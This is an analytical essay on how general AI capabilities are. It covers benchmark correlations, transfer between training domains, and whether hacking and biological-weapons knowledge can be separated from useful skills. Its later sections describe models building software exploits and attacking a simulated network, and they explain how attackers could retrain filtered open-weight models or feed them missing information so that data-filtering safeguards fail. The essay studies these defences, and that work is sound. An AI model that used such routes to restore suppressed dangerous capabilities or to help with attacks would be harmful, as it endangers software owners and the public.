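The different lengths of the periods may be another cause. The earlier group covers 13 months and the later one six, and in the toy model a narrower range of dates lowers the correlation even if nothing about the skills has changed. Krakauer considers the trend within each period negligible, but the same paper estimates that scores rose by 9 to 34 percentage points a year, depending on the benchmark. Some of the tests were also becoming too easy. When most models score near 100%, the remaining differences are largely noise, which doesn't correlate between tests.

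Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But subtracting what five tests have in common produces negative correlations in almost any data. If the tests have equal weight, each model's five remainders add up to zero, which makes the average correlation about −0.25.

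The evidence that AI is becoming less general is therefore weak. The sample also can't settle whether 2026 models are less general, because it ends in December 2025 and has few complete sets of scores after September 2024.

### Do the tests measure different things?

All these studies assume that a mathematics test measures mathematics and a reasoning test measures reasoning. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. If two tests with different names measure the same thing, a high correlation between their scores doesn't show how close two different skills are.

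In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped by what their makers said they measured. If the groups measured different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. A statistical model with one ability for both groups also predicted answers to individual questions about as well as one with a separate ability for each. Among the capability tests, only summarisation was clearly distinct from the others.

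AI systems that do well on one test may do well on most because reasoning and knowledge are close together in language models. But test scores may also be correlated because many questions require both. A model can fail a hard physics problem because it lacks either the facts or the logic, so results from such questions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

How a test is marked also matters. Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, while others use another AI model to judge written replies. In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared subject did. Part of the general factor may therefore reflect skill at a common test format.

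A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In one test of social bias, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct reply is that the question can't be answered. A model with a gender bias might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on this test agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other tests of bias.

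In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate each question's demands on 18 scales instead of relying on the benchmark's name. They then derive a profile of each model's abilities from the demands it can meet. For 15 models on 63 tasks, these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than the methods they tried that learned directly from past results, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

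The choice of tests and models can inflate the correlations as well. Epoch AI looks for widely used and economically valuable benchmarks, which developers have the most reason to train for. It also notes, in its essay on the Claude component, that tests tend to attract attention if the best models do badly on them. A more informative test would measure something unusual that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

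Comparisons across tests mostly leave out specialised systems, because a chess program or hurricane forecaster can't take a test of law or biology. If these systems were included, each would score very well on one test and fail the rest, which would shrink the general factor. The correlations therefore describe general-purpose models that developers built in similar ways, not AI as a whole.

### Tests of dangerous knowledge

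Scores in subjects related to dangerous knowledge closely follow general scores. In Ilić's analysis, a test of virology correlated with the general factor at 0.95 and a test of computer security at 0.96, about the same as most other subjects. A test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods correlated at only 0.57. The virology and security questions came from a general examination and did not cover how to make a weapon or break into a computer, so the correlations show only that models with higher general scores also tend to have more of the background knowledge.

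Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that many safety tests produced nearly the same ranking of models as a general capability score. Desai and colleagues confirmed this with newer models. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

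In tests of refusal, by contrast, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones that sounded dangerous. These tests measure which requests a model accepts, and its developer can change that without removing the underlying knowledge.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These can show that a model is better in one of these areas than its general ECI would suggest. But according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method rescales each index to match the general one, so the indexes cannot show whether, say, hacking skill is growing faster than other skills.

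### What correlations can show about distance

Correlations are most useful for predicting the results of tests nobody has run yet. Zhu took four tests of paid professional work or tool use, hid models' scores on each in turn, and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81%, though the simple average did better with some prediction methods. A regulator could use a general score this way to decide which new models to test first for dangerous capabilities.

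Such predictions depend on developers continuing to build models in much the same way. A company could produce a model that doesn't fit the pattern by leaving virology out of its training data or by training it intensively on virology. Past correlations don't show how much either approach would cost or how well it would work.

A correlation also doesn't measure lag. Suppose virology scores rise steadily, always three years behind programming scores. The scores would correlate perfectly, but regulators would still have three years between the two capabilities.

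A low correlation between two skills doesn't prove that they are far apart. Some developers may have trained for one skill and some for the other, even though a little fine-tuning would have given any of their models both. To find out whether one skill brings another closer, researchers have to train a model on the first and measure the effect on the second.

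## Does training an AI on one skill improve its other skills?

Training a model on one skill and then testing it on another gives stronger evidence than a correlation between the two skills across many models. The correlation may exist only because richer companies build models that are better at both. But if a copy of a model gets extra training in mathematics and then writes better programs than the original, the mathematics training is the likely cause, because nothing else changed.

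### The standard experiment

Researchers usually start from an open-weight model, one whose adjustable numbers anyone can download and retrain. They test it in domains A, B and C, train it further on A alone, and test it again in all three. Transfer from A to B is then

transfer ratio = gain on B / gain on A

Suppose a model scores 30% on accounting, 40% on contract law and 50% on medicine. After training on accounting, it scores 50%, 45% and 49%. Accounting rose by 20 points and contract law by 5, so the transfer ratio for contract law is 5/20, or 0.25. Medicine fell by 1 point, so its ratio is −1/20, or −0.05. A ratio of 1 would mean that the untrained skill improved by as many points as the trained one.

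Like any measure built on score points, the ratio depends on how hard the tests are. It can also mislead if training on A teaches the model something trivial, such as putting its answer where the marking program looks for it. Learning this could raise the score on B even if the two domains have nothing else in common.

The ratio also measures only how much better the model is at B before it has practised B. An accountant who moves into contract law may be no better than other beginners on the first day but still qualify in half the time. A low ratio therefore doesn't prove that B is far from A, because training on A may still have made B much quicker to learn.

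### Long tasks with tools

Several experiments from 2026 trained agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet to carry out tasks with many steps. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks, which typically took 30 to 40 steps. The model first imitated 3,000 good attempts by another model, then practised the tasks by reinforcement learning.

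None of the training tasks involved software engineering, but the model got better at it. Its success rate rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, and from 10% to 27.5% on office tasks held back for testing.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, compared the model's attempts before and after training to find out why it had improved. They concluded that it had learned better working habits rather than facts about software. For example, before this training, the model wrote correct code, then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. In an office task, it ruled out a university course as too elementary, then chose it anyway while rearranging an overloaded semester. The trained model kept to the original requirement in both cases. It also ran formal tests in 73% of its software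 attempts, up from 38%.

These results come from a single training run. The office test had only 40 tasks, so the gain there was seven more successes. The experiment can't show whether the imitation or the reinforcement learning produced the transfer, or whether training on software would have worked better. The researchers work for Surge AI, which supplies training data and benefits if such data proves widely useful.

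Surge AI also trained a stronger model directly on 1,700 programming tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report gains of 4.7 to 20 points on six outside programming benchmarks. The smallest gain was on SWE-Bench Pro, where office training had produced a larger gain. But the stronger model already solved 60% of the problems there before training, so the comparison doesn't show that office work is better practice for programming. The researchers again attribute the gains to better habits. On one benchmark, the median failed attempt before training had already passed 86% of the checks on the requested change.

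Experiments with smaller models found much less transfer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five simulated environments at a time. On average, the smaller model gained 51 points in the environment where it practised and the larger model gained 41, but both gained only about 3 points in the other environments. The average transfer ratios were about 0.07 and 0.08.

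In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in environments that included Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. They often found that the model got worse at other skills. The table compares some results from these studies, and those from Xi and colleagues are for their 7-billion-parameter model.

| Study | Practised | Tested on | Gain in practised skill (points) | Gain in tested skill (points) | Transfer ratio |
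|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Office tasks | Fixing software | 17.5 | 5.8 | 0.33 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Office tasks | Command-line work | 17.5 | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| Xi and colleagues | Quiz with a search engine | Online shopping | 14.9 | 18.5 | 1.24 |
| Xi and colleagues | Online shopping | Quiz with a search engine | 57.9 | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| Xi and colleagues | Moving around a grid world | Online shopping | 21.8 | −18.3 | −0.84 |
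| Liu and colleagues | Sokoban | Online shopping | 36.0 | −19.4 | −0.54 |

The quiz helped with shopping because both require searching. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, but the quiz taught it to search for the key details. Practising shopping seems to have barely helped with the quiz, partly because even direct practice raised the quiz score by only 15 points. Practising the quiz gave the model 32% of the improvement that direct practice would have given on shopping, while practising shopping gave it 14% of the improvement that direct practice would have given on the quiz. The difference between the two directions is therefore real, but much smaller than the raw gains in points suggest.

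Training in the grid world made the model worse in the shop because the grid world listed the allowed actions at every step. The model came to rely on the list, which the shop didn't provide.

### Losing a skill and being far from it

A negative ratio doesn't mean that two skills are incompatible. In one of Xi and colleagues' runs, a model learned shopping and then a crafting game. Its shopping score went from 86.5% to 86.3%, and it scored 82.5% on the game, compared with 80.9% for a model trained only on the game. Learning to shop first hardly raised the final game score, though these results don't show whether it made the game quicker to learn.

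Liu and colleagues trained a model on Sokoban when it had only recently learned to shop, through a short course of reinforcement learning. The Sokoban training cut its shopping success rate from 34.4% to 15%. When the model first imitated examples from several environments, including the shop, the same training cut the rate only from 38.3% to 34%. But this preparation made the model lose skills more easily if the examples didn't cover them.

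Liu and colleagues also found that other skills survived best when the practice environment gave the model a lot to read and required long plans. Realism mattered less, since training on Sokoban preserved other skills better than training in a simulated household did. The researchers also tried adding irrelevant details to the descriptions, such as the colour of a wall, so that the model had to pick out what mattered. This raised shopping success after Sokoban training from 15% to 24.8%, which was still lower than before the training. These findings come from four environments, which are too few to establish a general rule.

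### What mathematics training does for other subjects

Researchers have studied transfer from mathematics most closely, because a computer can easily mark the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, and another learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions. The table shows their scores in percent.

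| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Models learned almost the same amount of mathematics from reinforcement learning as from imitation, but the transfer ratio to programming was 0.42 for reinforcement learning and −0.35 for imitation. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in more than 20 existing models. The effect of training on other skills can therefore depend as much on the training method as on the skill being trained.

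A likely reason is that imitation pushes a model to copy all of its teacher's wording, including habits that have nothing to do with mathematics. Reinforcement learning instead builds on the model's own successful attempts. The researchers found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words less, and mostly affected words such as "but" and "so", which structure an argument. However, on the tasks needing little reasoning, the internal activity of both copies changed by almost the same amount on average, although their scores were very different.

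A model can learn from a teacher without losing other skills. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own attempts and the teacher guides them. *Ask to Distill* (2026) reports that training this way on programming improved results on all four mathematics tests, and that training on mathematics improved programming. Whether a model learns from its own attempts or from someone else's finished text may matter more than whether it has a teacher.

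Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average percentage improvement on other tests by the average percentage improvement in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, this ratio is about 0.8 for other reasoning tasks. Most of this comes from one planning test, where the score rose about sixfold, from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the ratio is about 0.15. All the trained copies scored between 65% and 70% on the planning test, so the original model may have failed for a simple reason, such as giving its answers in the wrong format.

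### Which subjects help one another?

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested more combinations. They assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and reading tables. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

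The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on problems from other domains, but they improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when they trained on problems from the same domain. The researchers suggest that pretraining had already taught the models a lot of mathematics, programming and science, and that almost any practice in reasoning helped them use it. If so, some of the apparent transfer came from recovering skills the models already had.

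Easy mathematics and programming tests also gained more from training on other domains than hard ones did. Training on harder mathematics problems raised the score on a difficult mathematics contest by 5.9 points compared with training on a mixture, but lowered the score on a simple programming test by 9.2 points. A model trained on all six domains together roughly matched or beat the specialised models in each domain, though it trained on six times as many problems in total.

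*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. But eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domains, so some of the losses may reflect poor training or unsuitable tests.

Their own experiments provide better evidence. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Mathematics training helped with programming but not with a group of tests covering law, medicine and finance. The researchers argue that mathematics and programming proceed by strict logical steps, while law and medicine depend more on background knowledge and judgement. Training on problems from a wide range of other subjects improved the model's mathematics but lowered its performance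 on the law, medicine and finance tests.

When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on a different model with 3 billion parameters, the average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, a transfer ratio of 0.22, whereas it had fallen by 1.8 points in the first model. The result therefore depends on the starting model as well as the subjects, and the strongest systems of 2026 may not behave like either of these small models.

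### What researchers have found inside networks

Transfer would be easier to predict if researchers could see which parts of a network each skill uses. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that match a recognisable idea, such as smallness. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. When they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, plus some specific to each language. It also used some of the same features both for plain addition and for working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

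Yudkowsky expected this kind of shared subproblem. If training improves a feature that the model uses for several subjects, the model could get better at all of them. But training could also change the feature in a way that makes the model better at one subject and worse at the others.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied why it can be hard to build a system with only one skill. One reason is that some skills build on others. The researchers had small networks determine whether a string of ones and zeros had an odd or even number of ones in certain positions. Each of four simple tasks used four positions, and a harder task combined all 16.

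Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained only on the hard task learned it, even with the same total number of examples. The broader training probably let the networks solve the four small problems first and then combine the results. A developer who wants only an advanced skill may therefore have to teach simpler ones too. But the researchers acknowledge that their task is artificial and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to read a vast collection of text before learning to drive.

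Another difficulty is that different skills can share parts of a network. The researchers trained networks on two separate families of these tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep. In many networks, they could still partly recover the other family's hard task with a little more training. When they first trained the network on the wanted task with a penalty that pushed unneeded connections towards zero, and then deleted neurons, they could not recover the unwanted skill.

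Michaud and colleagues also tried to shrink a language model with about a billion parameters into a specialist in the programming language Python. After some retraining, the model performed about as well when they had deleted parts at random as when they had deleted the parts that seemed least useful for Python. The method did not cleanly separate Python neurons from the rest. Shrinking the general model was still more efficient than training a small specialist from scratch, but they did not test whether the shrunken model had lost its other skills.

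Two skills can share neurons even if learning one does not improve the other. Removing one may then damage the other. Michaud and colleagues leave open the question of how models come to be so general. Developers should be able to extract the methods they want from a model that has learned a large collection of separate ones. But if the model relies on a single general method, it may be much harder to make a specialist as strong as the general model.

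### From simulations to the real world

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan treat transfer between skills as a way to test their opposing views of AI progress. Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried that companies might train a very general AI almost entirely on simulations and their own internal work, leaving the rest of the world with little warning. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought AI would have to learn many jobs inside real organisations, which would slow its progress.

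Both agreed that strong transfer from easily simulated tasks, such as games and programming, to messy real-world ones would favour Cotra's view. Narayanan said the most convincing evidence would be an AI that learned a real-world skill entirely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples included driving, planning a wedding, and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also be impressed by a system that did such a task reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell, because he expected costs to fall.

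Narayanan also thought it mattered how much harm a mistake does, since a research assistant that writes a flawed report does less harm than a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing. He doubted that better reasoning would make up for a poor understanding of context. He won every game of rock-paper-scissors he played with chatbots by letting them move first, and one model told him he must be good at reading robot minds.

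Cotra thought weakness in a few general abilities might be holding AI back, especially noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples. If these abilities reached human level, AI could become reliable at many tasks without a huge amount of practice at each. Surge AI's office experiment offers some support, because the model's habit of checking its work carried over to software problems. But the model still failed almost three quarters of those problems. A computer also marked both kinds of task, so the experiment tested transfer only between well-defined tasks.

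The small average gains in Xi and colleagues' experiments fit Narayanan's view better than Cotra's. But those models practised in only one environment at a time, and Cotra expected companies to train models on as many domains as possible. Neither result settles the disagreement, and outsiders can't easily test the leading models because they don't know what those models have already practised.

### What does spending on training tasks show?

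Epoch AI pointed out in its essay on the Claude component that developers would have little reason to spend heavily on specialised training tasks if general training were enough. Surge AI's office tasks were costly to write, and Liu and colleagues note that simulated environments are expensive to build and sometimes impossible to create for a company's private systems.

The spending is good evidence against complete transfer, but even with strong transfer, developers could still have to buy a lot of training examples. Cotra imagined that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the real-world examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. Games would then be 0.999 of the way to law by the closeness formula, counting only the real-world examples. If each example cost $1,000, the developer would still have to spend $10 million.

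Strong transfer could increase total spending. Without the games, the legal examples would cost $10 billion, and the developer might not buy them. At $10 million, law becomes worth adding, and accountancy and insurance may too. Developers may also buy specialised tasks partly because they expect training on them to improve other skills, as office work did with software. A large bill could therefore mean either that each new skill was expensive or that developers bought many cheap ones.

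A more informative measure would be how many examples a developer needs to bring a model up to the same standard in each new field. If that number falls from one generation of models to the next, new skills are getting closer to existing ones, even if total spending rises.

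## Can hacking and biological-weapons knowledge be separated from useful skills?

Developers want AI that can write and repair software without helping criminals break into it, and that can help doctors and biologists without helping anyone make a biological weapon. In both cases the useful and dangerous capabilities belong to the same subject, so they may be very closely linked. So far, hacking ability has risen along with programming ability even when a developer tried to hold it back, but researchers have kept dangerous biological knowledge out of small models with little visible loss of other abilities.

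### Claude Mythos Preview

To break into software, an attacker usually finds a flaw and then builds an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner didn't intend. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was far better at building exploits than the company's earlier models.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that used known flaws in the Firefox web browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times. In a second test, the researchers ran models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went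 higher, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute its improvement at hacking to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which they say also made it better at repairing flaws. If so, hacking and programming are so closely related that a developer who improves one will also improve the other.

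General improvement can produce a sudden jump in hacking ability because an exploit may need many steps that all have to work. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole exploit about 1% of the time. If its success rate on each step rises to 95%, it will complete it about 36% of the time.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic did train the model on hacking tasks, and that this caused most of the jump. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because there is plenty of free software to practise on, and checking whether an attack has worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had systems for training models on programming, and it could have turned the hacking tests it had built for safety checks into practice tasks. Mythos Preview's scores also rose most in hacking, substantially in programming and less in most other subjects, as one would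 expect from targeted training.

This case is circumstantial, and Anthropic's statement appears to contradict it. But the statement includes the word "explicitly", so it doesn't rule out incidental training. Developers could train a model to find and repair flaws, or include security puzzles among thousands of other programming tasks, without intending to teach it to attack.

The two explanations differ less than they seem to about how close hacking is to programming. Even if Anthropic did train the model on hacking, the model probably needed strong programming skills before it could succeed often enough to learn from the practice. Other companies with good programming models could then add hacking fairly easily. The explanations disagree mainly about whether a developer can improve a model's programming without also improving its hacking.

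Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well models build exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The leap in building exploits was therefore real, but either explanation could account for its size.

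The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credit to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones if anyone had paid for the search. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

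Even within hacking, skill at defense arrived before skill at attack. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. For a while, a company could have sold a useful security assistant that was poor at attacks. Separating the two skills would be harder in a stronger model, because exploiting a suspected flaw is a good way to check that it is real. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at building exploits. Removing that skill would probably make the model worse at defense too.

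### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a more direct test in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of Kimi K3, which was released in July, with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as this training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises and to security material in the general data used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully chosen text. A developer can therefore train a model on security tasks without meaning to teach it to hack, which is the possibility that Anthropic's wording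 leaves open.

Moonshot planned to release K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, so it removed security-related data from both training stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It also trained a version with the security-related data left in. The company then gave the models recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system, and counted how many they could turn into working exploits. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores. The last column is the number of successes for each failure.

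| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.50 |
| K3.1 Pro, hacking data removed (the released model) | 81.0% | 4.26 |
| K3.1 Pro, hacking data kept | 90.5% | 9.53 |

With the hacking data, the score rose by 57.2 points from K3. Without it, the score rose by 47.7 points, so the share of the gain that survived was

47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 83%

This figure makes the removal look slightly less effective than it was, because points near the top of a scale are harder to gain. Going from 81% to 90.5% means halving the number of failures. A common alternative is to compare the logarithms of the odds, which treats every doubling of the odds as an equal step:

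ln(4.26 / 0.50) / ln(9.53 / 0.50) ≈ 73%

The removal therefore reduced the model's gain by between about a sixth and just over a quarter, depending on the scale. Neither scale is the correct one, but the model kept most of its improvement on both.

The most important limitation is that Moonshot removed data only from the later training. K3's pretraining data probably included a great deal about computer security, and K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned. The extra programming training may have taught K3.1 Pro to use that knowledge. The comparison is good evidence that such a model can become strong at hacking through training on other skills, but it doesn't show that a model with no security material in its training data would do the same.

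The filter may also have missed some material, since ordinary programming tasks often involve repairing flaws. The version with the hacking data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts at each, and extra attempts can hide differences between strong models. For example, a model that succeeds half the time on every task would solve 87.5% of them within three attempts. This was also Moonshot's own test, and it compared only two training runs.

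Independent tests of the released model fit the same picture. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and other work in a command-line terminal | 13% | 67% |
| Hacking (an index of several tests) | 41% | 64% |
| Scientific programming | 59% | 61% |
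| Research-level physics | 23% | 25% |

The model's hacking scores improved much more than its physics scores, even though Moonshot had removed the hacking data and kept the rest. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but the pattern suggests that whatever made the model better at long practical tasks with a computer also made it better at hacking. Scientific programming hardly improved, so better coding in general doesn't fully explain the hacking gains.

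Anyone who downloads the released model can try to restore what Moonshot took out. That may not be expensive, because the company removed data only from the later stages of training and the model kept most of the skill. An attacker may not even need to restore it, since a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored higher than the filtered Kimi on the same test, at 85.7% according to Moonshot's own figures.

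### Why was Kimi K3 weak at hacking?

Kimi K3 may be a counterexample to the idea that hacking skill comes automatically with general ability. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks in July 2026 but lagged far behind them in hacking.

The evidence on hacking comes from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored about 32% on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, and K3 never ran its own code on the target. The most capable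 models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3 did somewhat better at attacking a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

One suggested cause is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the hacking results as some support for the accusation. A model trained largely on another model's answers might do well on the subjects those answers covered and badly elsewhere. If US companies block most answers about hacking, a distilled model would have few to learn from. K3's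 weakness would then come from how Moonshot trained it, and would be weak evidence about how close hacking is to programming.

K3 may also have been weaker in general than its scores on popular benchmarks suggested. It lagged well behind in mathematics too, a skill nobody had tried to withhold. AISI had earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking, so K3's results were roughly in line with the usual lag. K3 shows that a model can look strong overall and still be poor at building exploits, but three months later, more post-training had removed much of that weakness.

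### Mathematics and cryptography

Hacking ability can also come from subjects other than programming, such as mathematics. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always been present in the underlying mathematics. They aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies have published neither their methods nor how they trained the models, so it isn't clear how much came from general mathematical skill and how much from practice at cryptography. Still, this is a case of mathematical ability extending to security. Data filtering could not easily have prevented it, because developers can remove descriptions of known attacks from the training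 data, and these weaknesses had not yet been published. Anthropic and OpenAI are instead strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with such attacks.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

Researchers have tested data filtering most thoroughly on biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full collection and the others on versions that left out documents that might help someone understand biological weapons.

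The researchers measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. The questions are harmless but cover subjects that a weapon-maker would need to understand. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of 25%. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%, so filtering could lower the score by only about 25 points before it was no better than guessing.

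Filtering left the models with little knowledge of this material, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. It used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list. This was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those used in a later stage. In the milder version, a small AI model checked the suspect documents from the later stage and classified nearly half as acceptable.

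That second figure gives some idea of what a crude filter discards. A document about pathogens may be a vaccine study or a hospital guide. A model could become worse at a small specialism such as virology with little effect on its general test scores, so "no loss in unrelated abilities" doesn't rule out a loss for the people who work closest to the dangerous subject.

The filtered models' knowledge of biological threats also remained limited after the researchers fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject, over 10,000 training steps. The best methods applied after training withstood less than a tenth as much retraining. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. Filtering made the dangerous knowledge harder to add, but the experiment doesn't show that a well-equipped group couldn't add it.

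More seriously, filtering didn't stop the models from using the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt or they could find it with a search tool, because they could still read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues found that a further safeguard, added after training, helped with this problem. But none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the information.

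In the same year, Anthropic researchers also trained classifiers to find and remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites that study and *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that carefully filtering whole documents effectively suppresses such knowledge.

### Filtering words instead of documents

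A dangerous sentence may appear in an otherwise useful document, and a model can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from English documents that only occasionally contained a few French words. A filter that removes whole documents must either leave the dangerous sentences in or throw away a lot of harmless text with them.

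Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have truly dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to prevent the models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects, especially biology. In one version of the filtering, the model could see the medical words but did not learn to predict them. In another, the researchers replaced those words with a blank marker.

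After token filtering, the largest models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. When they answered ordinary health questions in their own words, they were correct about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model. But their scores in biology, other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall.

The researchers also compared how well filtered and unfiltered models predicted medical text. With token filtering, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. These ratios measure how much each filter slowed learning. They may overstate how hard it would be to restore the model's medical knowledge, because someone who had the missing text could train the model on it directly and might make up the difference much faster.

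Filtering could separate medicine from biology, but not perfectly. Stricter filters made the models worse at predicting biological text as well as medical text. For the same loss in medicine, token filtering caused less loss in biology than document filtering did.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, even though a larger model can learn more from any fragments that remain and may be able to work out missing facts from related ones. The largest model tested was more than 1,000 times smaller than Kimi K3, so this trend may not hold at the size of the strongest systems.

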